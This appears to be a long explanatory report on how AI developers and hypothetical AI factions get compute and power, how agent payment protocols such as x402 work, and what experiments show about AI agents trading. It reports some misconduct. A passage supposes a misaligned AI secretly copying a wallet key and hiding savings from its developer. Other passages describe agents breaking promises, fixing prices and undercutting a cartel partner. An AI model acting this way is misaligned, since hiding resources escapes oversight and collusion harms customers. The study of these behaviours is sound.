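Developers get most of their compute through multi-year contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI, $671.5 billion for Anthropic and $70.9 billion for Microsoft, the third largest buyer. The totals include optional amounts that the buyers may never spend. They also exclude the data centres that companies such as Google build for themselves, so they overstate the top two buyers' dominance.

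Anthropic's amended securities filing of November 2026 gives a larger figure of about $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

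OpenAI has published no such filing, but a private presentation from July projected that it would spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Because this is a projection, it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's commitments.

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the compute. If a developer commits to $10 billion a year and uses only 60 percent of the capacity, each unit it uses costs two thirds more than planned. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can mostly cut their usage or leave at short notice. Take-or-pay gives a supplier the confidence to build, but it could leave a developer with large bills just when its income falls.

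Prepayment gives the supplier more protection, so a faction with cash can get terms that are unavailable to one with only good prospects. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors in its 2025 prospectus that customers on long contracts typically pay 15 to 25 percent in advance.

Suppliers also finance their customers, much as in the auction example. In April 2026, Amazon committed another $25 billion of equity to Anthropic, most of it tied to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment site inter.capital. Broadcom went further in October. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops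 a $63bn chip deal*). Such deals let a developer bid far more than its own savings would allow, and they give suppliers a say in which developers can bid at all.

A developer that needs compute sooner can rent it for a short period, at prices that change quickly. In *$2 H100s* (2024), Eugene Cheah described how the hourly rent for an Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, fell from about $8 in 2023 to about $2 a year later as new supply reached the market. By the third quarter of 2026, developers were paying a premium for short-term capacity. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than its long contracts. It attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to this short-term compute, but also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

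Anthropic gets some of its compute from a rival, SpaceX, which has its own AI business and has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. At full delivery this would cost about $3.1 billion a month, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first few months (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). So a company with enough money can buy a large amount of computing power from a competitor, for as long as the competitor would rather have the money.

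### Paying for power

Electricity has real auctions. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds one for capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available in a future year. The sellers bid, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity. It pays every successful plant in an area the same price.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt-day in most of the region | Total cost |
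|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |

The prices for 2026 and 2027 were the highest that PJM's rules allowed. Without the cap, the 2027 price would have been about $530. Even at the capped price, the December 2025 auction for 2027 left PJM about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. A higher price could have kept some old plants open, but developers can seldom build a large new one in the 18 months between that auction and the year it covered. In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors urged PJM to hold a separate auction in which technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts, which would guarantee builders an income for longer.

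These prices are painful for households but small for AI developers. At $333.44 per megawatt-day, capacity for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $122 million a year, while the data centre and its chips cost tens of billions of dollars. Developers could pay several times as much for power with little effect on their total costs. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about 40 percent of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres. PJM spreads that cost across its customers, so other customers pay more because of the developers' demand, as A and B did in the compute auction.

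A developer willing to pay almost any price for power may still have to wait for it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage waiting for a grid connection in the United States at the end of 2024. Projects that came online in 2023 had typically waited about five years. Most of the proposals will never go ahead. Of the capacity for which developers requested a connection between 2000 and 2019, 13 percent was running by the end of 2024.

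Requiring applicants to commit money can shorten a queue by driving out those who aren't serious. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began to require new data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserved, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Requests for connections fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This is another take-or-pay arrangement, and it favours applicants who can afford to pay for power they turn out not to need.

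Other developers avoid the queue by generating power on site. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI brought gas turbines to Memphis so that its Colossus data centre could start before the grid could fully supply it. But gas turbines have a waiting list too. By the end of 2025 the manufacturer GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of them, or four years of output at the rate it hoped to reach in 2026. Customers pay to reserve a place on its production schedule, and a rich faction can buy a place from someone ahead of it, but that doesn't increase the number of turbines made.

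### When the seller won't sell

Price decides who gets the chips only if the supplier lets it rise until demand matches supply. If the supplier in the auction example fixed the price at $5, the four factions would want 130 units but only 100 would be available, so the supplier would have to choose who got less than they wanted. Something similar happened with Nvidia's chips. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, said in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's chief executive to dinner and begged him to accept more of their money for chips.

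Suppliers may also want the compute themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and several suppliers, and it has begun to lease dedicated data centres. But Google and Amazon are helping to finance that plan, so Anthropic still depends on its rivals. In a close race for a decisive strategic advantage, an owner of chips might refuse any price, since money would be of little use to the loser.

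Governments can stop a sale that both buyer and seller want. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials had also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, partly to support domestic suppliers. Some buyers get around the American controls by paying smugglers. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

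Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work per unit of electricity. A Chinese developer with unlimited money could outbid other Chinese developers for Huawei's chips, but it couldn't quickly get Huawei to make as many as Nvidia does.

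Governments also allocate compute and power by rule. India's government offers researchers and start-ups time on tens of thousands of chips at a subsidised rate of less than a dollar an hour. A Texas law from 2025 lets the grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency, whatever they pay for electricity. Segal warns that AI firms could likewise cut weaker states off from compute in a dispute over tax or regulation.

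Even a signed contract may not produce any compute. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, almost a quarter of the total, either can be cancelled or depend on conditions such as the supplier securing financing, facilities or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of its deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027. A faction that expects a decisive contest next year would gain little from capacity that arrives after the contest.

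### AI agents as bidders

In all these deals, people decide what to buy, but computer scientists have long suggested that programs could bid for computing time themselves. The best-known proposal, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988), describes software made of many small programs that own resources, charge one another for services, and buy processor time and storage. A program that did useful work would earn enough to keep running, and no central planner would need to know what every program was for.

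In a simple auction for processor time, a program with a low bid might never run. Miller and Drexler proposed letting a program's bid rise while it waits. Say a backup job opens at 1 credit and raises its bid by 1 every minute, while a steady stream of urgent jobs bids 10. After about ten minutes, the backup job outbids them and runs. For storage, they proposed that programs pay rent and recover it from whoever relies on them. The system would then delete data that nobody was willing to pay for.

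Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues built *Spawn* (1992), a system in which programs bid for time on idle workstations, and those with more funding got roughly proportionally more time. Stokely and colleagues reported in 2009 that Google had tried internal auctions in which engineering teams used budgets to bid for processors, memory and storage in different data centres. This encouraged teams to move work from crowded sites to emptier ones. Google issued the budgets, which had no value outside the company, like the credits that a singleton might give its copies.

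The best-known commercial attempt at a market for compute began in 2009, when Amazon started auctioning its spare cloud capacity at prices that were supposed to follow supply and demand. *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (Agmon Ben-Yehuda et al., 2011) concluded from price records that Amazon had probably been setting most prices itself, using a random minimum within a narrow range. In 2017 Amazon stopped requiring customers to bid and moved to smoother prices. Many customers seem to prefer a predictable bill to an auction they have to watch, although AI agents could watch one at almost no cost.

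*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the idea to AI agents. It suggests that agents acting for different people could bid for scarce resources, including compute, with equal budgets of a special currency. In the first auction, equal budgets would stop A from winning simply because it was rich. But the designers would have to give budgets to people rather than agents, or anyone could get ten budgets by running ten agents. They would also have to stop people from selling the currency for ordinary money, since otherwise the rich could buy larger budgets.

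Having AI agents bid for compute with money they control is still a proposal. Cloud companies already let software rent machines automatically, and an agent with access to an account can do so within any limit the account's owner sets. But inside AI companies, planners and schedulers generally assign the chips. Anthropic, for instance, has built software that decides which jobs run on which suppliers' hardware. An agent that bid for compute with money it controlled would need an income, a way to pay, and a cloud company willing to accept it as a customer.

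## How do AI agents pay one another?

An AI agent can already buy a service online without a person approving each purchase. Some agents pay with digital tokens through a protocol called x402, and others use a person's card through newer schemes with safeguards for agents. These systems move money well but do much less to make a seller deliver what it promised. Several companies and governments can also block payments.

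### One x402 payment, step by step

Agents that use x402 usually pay in a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary currency, usually one dollar per token. The tokens move on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. The name x402 comes from the web status code 402, "Payment Required". According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), web standards had included the code since 1997, but no payment system at the time could handle very small payments.

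Suppose an agent wants some market data that costs one cent. The x402 specification and Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describe these steps:

1. The agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request for the data.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and states its terms. It wants 10,000 units of the stablecoin USDC (a dollar is a million units) at a given address, within 60 seconds.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount and that address. The authorisation expires after about a minute and contains a random number, so nobody can use it twice. The agent then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
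4. The server sends the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain for it. The facilitator checks that the signature is genuine, that the wallet holds enough money, and that the details match the server's terms.
5. The server prepares the data. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, pays the network's fee and waits for confirmation.
6. The server sends the agent the data and a receipt.

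The agent needs a wallet but no account with the seller. Circle, which issues USDC, describes x402 as a negotiation protocol and "not a payment system itself". The blockchain settles the payment, which makes it final.

Cards are impractical for sales this small because the minimum card fee is about 30 cents, according to OpenZeppelin (2026). Blockchains are cheaper. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that the typical payment on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, was about 0.6 cents, and that network fees were about a fifth of that. The facilitators pay these fees and mostly charge nothing, so they currently subsidize the system.

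### What AP2, ACP and the card networks add

An x402 signature proves that whoever controls the wallet approved the payment, but not that the wallet's owner wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with this through "mandates", which are digitally signed permissions.

Say a user wants running shoes for less than $100. If the user is at the screen, they approve and sign the final basket. If not, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs the basket with its own key. A checkout mandate lets the shop verify that the basket is within the limits, and a payment mandate lets the company that provides the card or other means of payment do the same. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a language model may not run the screen on which the user signs. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but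 AP2 leaves the decision to others.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) covers the checkout. The agent opens a checkout with the seller, which works out the price, tax and delivery. A payment provider then replaces the card details with a one-time token, according to ACP's *Delegate payment* page. The token works only for one seller and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, so a thief who stole a token for a shoe shop couldn't spend it anywhere else. Sellers decide which agents to accept. ACP's *Architecture* page defines the buyer as a human.

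The card networks mainly add ways to recognize agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests so that a shop can tell approved agents from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them card tokens with limits. Both use the usual card system, in which a bank approves each payment and the cardholder can dispute it afterwards. Visa also contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the payments company Tempo built for small purchases by software. That protocol handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in 2026, with payments averaging 22 cents.

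A business can combine these systems, and AP2 already works with x402. In AP2, ACP and the card schemes, a customer first gives an agent permission to spend, whereas x402 lets anyone who controls a wallet pay, including an AI system acting for itself.

### How much do agents really spend?

Because blockchains are public, several groups have counted x402 payments. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics company Chainalysis found more than 138 million on Base by the third quarter of 2026, over 87 percent of them for less than 10 cents. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the rival company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million across Base, Solana and Polygon, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each on average. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an academic study, also looked at Base. The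 table adds a count from Visa and one from the trading firm Keyrock that OpenZeppelin cites.

| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million | – |
| TRM Labs | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |
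| Visa, adjusted | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

Most payments can be tiny even when the average is 26 cents, because a few large ones make up most of the total value. According to TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), payments above $1 made up 95 percent of the value on Base.

The totals differ partly because the counts cover different networks and dates, but that can't be the whole explanation. Keyrock's count ends five months before TRM's, yet its dollar total is higher. The Chainalysis count for Base runs about three months longer than that of Ling and colleagues but is only slightly higher, even though Bitquery found 9.7 million payments of this type on Base in August alone. The analysts are probably using different rules. Blockchain records don't label payments as "x402", so analysts have to identify them by the kind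 of signature and by who relayed the payment. A loose rule can greatly inflate the total. Bitquery counted every payment with the same kind of signature on five networks and got $2.6 billion for August 2026, but 88 percent of that went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains.

A bigger disagreement is over how many payments are real purchases. Ling and colleagues traced who had funded each wallet and found that 21 percent of the payments on Base went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64 percent passed between wallets that appeared to be linked. In one case, an operator put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's collecting address, which sent 98 percent of the money back to the original funder. Because facilitators pay the network fees, whoever produces this traffic pays almost nothing. The fees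 for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each.

Ling and colleagues put independent trade at between about $188,000 and $20.3 million. They give a range because some linked payments may be a platform's bookkeeping for real customers.

Hodge also tried to separate payments by AI agents from payments by ordinary scripts, which look the same in the records. He removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Under a generous test, he counted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. Under a strict test, he also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or purchases from more than one seller. About $1.9 million (7.5 percent) passed the generous test, and about $150,000 (0.6 percent) passed the strict one. Both tests could miss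 an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price.

Chainalysis has some evidence of more serious use. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. But an operator running a loop would also spend its deposits quickly, so this evidence is inconclusive. The sums are small by any count. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was almost 190 times the total TRM found in 16 months.

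### Payment without delivery

A buyer can't reverse an x402 payment once the blockchain has confirmed it. In the example above, the server collects its cent before sending the data, so a dishonest server could keep the money and send nothing. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that x402 has no way to hold money back until the seller delivers, and that a refund is a separate payment. The risk hardly matters for one cent, since the agent can use another seller next time. A faction buying a year of compute in advance would need more protection.

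Things can also go wrong by accident. In tests for *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), payment and service sometimes came apart.

It is harder to check that a service is as good as the seller claims than to check that it was delivered. Some companies charge for AI reasoning that the customer never sees, so the customer has to trust the seller's count of how much was used. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) finds that the same limit applies to any service that hides its computation and charges by use. Loyalty is even harder to check. A faction could send an ally a million dollars in seconds, but paying quickly does nothing to keep the ally loyal. It may even leave the payer worse off, since the money can't be recovered if the ally changes sides.

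Escrow can protect buyers as well as allies. One escrow contract on Base handled merchant checkouts in August 2026. Bitquery counted 168,506 payments into it, of which 168,413 went through to the seller. Only 70 ended in a refund, either because nearly all the buyers got what they wanted or because few of them complained.

Whoever holds the payment still has to judge the work. A program can do this only in simple cases, such as checking that a file matches an agreed digital fingerprint. Harder cases need a judge, and the seller can bribe the judge. If the judge earns a 1 percent fee on a $10,000 job, a seller that did nothing could offer $1,000, ten times the fee, and still keep almost $9,000.

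Reputation is supposed to help buyers avoid such sellers. ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, has one register for agents' identities and another for their ratings. A third, for independent checks of their work, was not yet running in May 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the first two on three networks. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the network, had a valid file that listed at least one service.

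The ratings are easy to fake. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect scores of 100 that it takes to raise the average to t is

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t).

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten perfect scores to raise its average to 90. A rating costs about 0.27 cents on Base, so ten would cost less than 3 cents. But ERC-8004 sets almost no limit on the size of a score, so one extremely high rating is enough. Agents may not rate themselves, but their owners can rate them from new wallets. Xiong and colleagues found that 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the network, seemed to belong to coordinated groups.

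Accepting ratings only from customers who can prove that they paid would stop only the laziest cheats, because the loops that Ling and colleagues found show that an operator can pay itself at almost no cost. Reputation should work better for sellers with a steady income to lose. Of the Base sellers that took at least 1,000 payments in July 2026, 97 percent were still trading in August, compared with about 5 percent of those that took fewer than ten. An AI faction with a large, lasting business could build a reputation, but a small one could cheat and return under another name.

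### Who can stop the money

The issuer of a stablecoin has the most direct control over it. USDC accounted for 99.6 percent of the value that TRM found, and Circle, which issues USDC, can block any address and so freeze the USDC there. In August 2022 it froze about $75,000 after the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. The dollars behind the tokens can also become inaccessible. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of Circle's reserves, and USDC briefly traded below 90 cents.

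Wallet providers can stop an agent before it spends anything. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has added budgets and time limits to its payment service for agents. An agent that holds its own key can avoid its provider's limits, but it can't prevent Circle from freezing the tokens it issues.

Facilitators have less power than their market share suggests. One operator relays about 64 percent of the x402 payments on Base, according to Ling and colleagues, and could refuse to serve a faction. But Cloudflare, which helped develop x402, notes that a facilitator doesn't hold the money, and a seller can use another one or submit the transfer itself. Coinbase has more power because, as the operator of Base, it decides which transactions enter the ledger next. Users can bypass it through Ethereum, on which Base depends, but this is slower.

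Card networks can decline a payment, cancel an agent's token or cut off a whole country. Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in March 2022. Their Russian-issued cards stopped working abroad but still worked in Russia, because the country had built its own system for domestic payments. An AI faction could also prepare for exclusion by building its own payment system, but could use it only to trade with partners who had adopted it too.

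A court can order Circle to freeze tokens, a bank to hand over a balance, or a person to give up a key, but it can't rewrite a blockchain. These orders work only on parties within the court's reach, so an AI system that held its own key and had no known owner would be hard to pursue directly.

### Who owns an agent's money?

Since AI systems can't own property, an agent's balance belongs to the person or company it works for, and so do its contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took a similar view after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered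 the airline to pay.

An AI system could control money it doesn't own. If it secretly copied the key to a wallet, for example, it could spend everything in it. But if a rival then stole the money, the system couldn't go to court to get it back. Its developer could sue for it, and might also claim whatever the system had earned. A misaligned AI's savings are therefore safe only while they are hidden or out of everyone else's reach.

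It may be fairly easy to hide who owns an agent. Hodge notes that people can declare in a public register that they own an agent's address, but most don't, and the claims are unverified. But a seller has good reason to demand payment in advance from a customer it can't identify or sue.

An AI system depends on a human intermediary, but running a company could make its position more secure. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could run an American limited liability company after the last human member leaves. However, some state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and it is unclear whether courts would accept the arrangement.

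### How far is this from a neutral settlement layer?

A neutral settlement layer would let any faction pay any other without a rival being able to block the payment. Today's systems are far from neutral. The rules of x402 are fairly neutral, since anyone can use them and they allow other tokens and networks. The foundation that looks after them started in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. But nearly all the money is in a token issued by one American company, which has to obey American courts. Two AI developers in good standing with the United States could treat the system as neutral, but a faction that the American government regarded as a threat could lose its money overnight.

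Factions could switch to a cryptocurrency without an issuer, such as bitcoin, so that no company could freeze their balances. But bitcoin's price swings widely, and nearly all x402 sellers want USDC. Someone also has to run the ledger. Ethereum gives the right to confirm transactions to those who lock up a deposit of its currency, ether. Anyone who controlled more than a third of these deposits could stop payments from becoming final. A very rich faction could therefore buy the power to delay its rivals' payments, although the attack would be expensive and other users could organise to exclude the attacker.

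States don't have a neutral system for settling payments either. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia kept trading, but it relied more on China's currency, which gave China more power over Russia's payments. Rival AI factions could spread their money across issuers in several countries so that no single freeze would cover all of it, but each balance would still depend on a government that might side with a rival.

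## What do AI agents do when they can trade and make contracts?

Experiments suggest that language models cooperate much more when they can agree on payments that someone is certain to enforce. When nobody enforces their deals, models still trade and make promises, but some also fix prices, undercut their partners and lie to suppliers.

### Contracts in four simple games

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by being selfish, although everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in four such games:

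- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2.
- In the public goods game, three players have 1 point each. A point that someone contributes grows to 1.5 and all three share it equally, so the contributor gets back only 0.5.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the lower bidder gets $2 more and the higher bidder $2 less.
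- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. If both cooperate they get 10 each, but a partner who keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were told to maximise their own points. With no outside help, the newer models nearly always chose the selfish action, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and scored lowest.

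Tewolde and colleagues then tried four remedies. With repetition, the same players kept meeting, and each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another. With reputation, players met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A mediator could play for any player who asked, following a plan that all the players knew in advance. A contract attached payments to the players' actions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

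| Remedy | Average payoff | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these remedies can support full cooperation among selfish players. The differences therefore come from how well the models used them.

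Each player drafted a contract, and everyone voted for all the drafts they approved of. Before playing, they decided whether to accept the draft with the most votes. Only the winning contract counted, so nobody could undermine it with a separate promise, as A did in Jackson and Wilkie's shared project.

A contract for the prisoner's dilemma might make a player who defects pay the other 2 points. Two cooperators still get 2 points each. Defecting against a cooperator would normally bring 3 points, but the fine reduces that to 1. Cooperating with a defector brings 2 points, all from the fine, while defecting against a defector brings 1, because the two fines cancel out. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

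This works because the experiment's software applied every payment automatically. Suppose instead that a court collects the fine only some of the time. Defecting gains a player 1 point, so the contract holds only if

chance of collection × fine > 1.

A fine of 2 points works only if the court succeeds more than half the time. A fine of 10 points works even if the court succeeds only 15 percent of the time, but the players must have 10 points to lose. So where enforcement is weak, a rich faction can make more believable promises than a poor one.

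The models were fairly good at drafting contracts. In most games, at least one draft won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, which was harder, Claude's drafts succeeded 83 percent of the time and the other models' drafts 50 to 67 percent. One good draft was often enough for the whole group, so a model that drafted badly could still benefit from a contract from a better drafter.

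Some models gained much more than others. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice, a weakness that mostly disappeared once the models that occasionally defected became rare.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to better-scoring models. The models didn't learn during its 1,000 steps, but each one's share of the population grew when it earned more than average and shrank when it earned less. With no remedy, these shifts drove out the more cooperative models, and payoffs fell even further. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, they drove out the models that handled the remedy badly, and payoffs rose almost to the maximum. Early success didn't always last. In the public goods game with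 contracts, Qwen had the second-highest score at first but the second-lowest by the end, when it faced a different mix of partners.

Contracts initially did better than mediators because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to hand their decisions to the mediator, even when its plan was good. Once those models were rare, contracts, mediators and repetition all worked equally well, and repetition needs no enforcer. The results support contracts as a way to cooperate, but they don't suggest that capable models need payments to do so.

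Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, and they cooperated slightly less when they had more information about the past. This casts some doubt on the argument that AI factions would keep their promises to protect their reputations. But the models saw only three rounds of history, and all six are well behind the best models of December 2026. A faction choosing an ally would probably study the candidate's record more carefully than these models did.

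### An economy without a script

In *CoopEval*, the experimenters chose the games. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) instead gave agents ways to work, pay one another and vote, without telling them how to use these. Each of its 24 main simulated worlds ran for up to 25 days and had six identical agents, built on either GPT or DeepSeek.

Each agent began with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day and another 0.08 each time it called its language model, and it dropped out when it had none left. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only an agent assigned to a puzzle could earn its reward. In six worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles. In another six, the agents held the same elections, but the software assigned the puzzles at random and the leader had no power.

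These economies were poor. The agents in the 12 worlds started with 2,736 units between them and earned only 944 more by solving 62 puzzles. They still made 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units. Many were emergency aid. In 34 cases, the recipient didn't have enough energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. The agents in two of the 12 worlds never transferred anything. The agents in a separate world without puzzles also made no transfers, although they held elections and exchanged 83 messages.

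Zhang and Shang found 20 loans across all the worlds. They counted a loan only if the borrower sent energy back within a day, so this figure can't show how often borrowers defaulted.

Some candidates also offered puzzles in return for votes. In the six worlds with a powerful leader, agents made ten such promises. They kept four and clearly broke one. In the other five cases, the agent may have lost the election, or some other condition wasn't met. One candidate, A5, promised A4 one of the three puzzles in return for its support, won, and gave all three to other agents. A5 later admitted breaking the promise. The rules gave A4 no compensation, although it could vote for someone else next time.

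Giving the leader control over work made the agents less equal. Zhang and Shang averaged two Gini coefficients, one for puzzle assignments and one for energy. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one party has everything. The average was 0.085 higher with a powerful leader, mostly because energy became more unequal. Leaders assigned themselves more puzzles, but they also assigned work more reliably than the random system did. Puzzles went unassigned on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. With only six worlds of each kind, the size of these effects is uncertain.

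In four further worlds, agents could still see and transfer energy but no longer needed it to survive. They had little reason to send it or ask for it, and transfers fell to 1, from 41 in the matching ordinary worlds. Control over work still brought influence, and the agents held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of puzzles, nine of which they kept. This fits the idea that money gives a faction power only while it buys something others need. It also shows that agents can trade favours without money.

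Zhang and Shang see these deals as economic behaviour that emerged on its own. The models had no instructions to make them, but they had learned from human writing, which is full of loans and election promises. AI systems trained on less human writing might organise themselves differently.

### Price-fixing among vending machines

Tests in which AI agents run businesses add customers and suppliers, who can also lose from the agents' deals. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into giving them discounts.

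Anthropic's partner in that project, the testing company Andon Labs, also runs a simulated version, in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. In the competitive version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances:

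| Model | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models earned 12 to 27 percent less when they had to compete. This gives them a reason to form a cartel, an agreement among sellers to keep prices high. A cartel is also a form of cooperation, but it makes customers pay more.

In an earlier Arena game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

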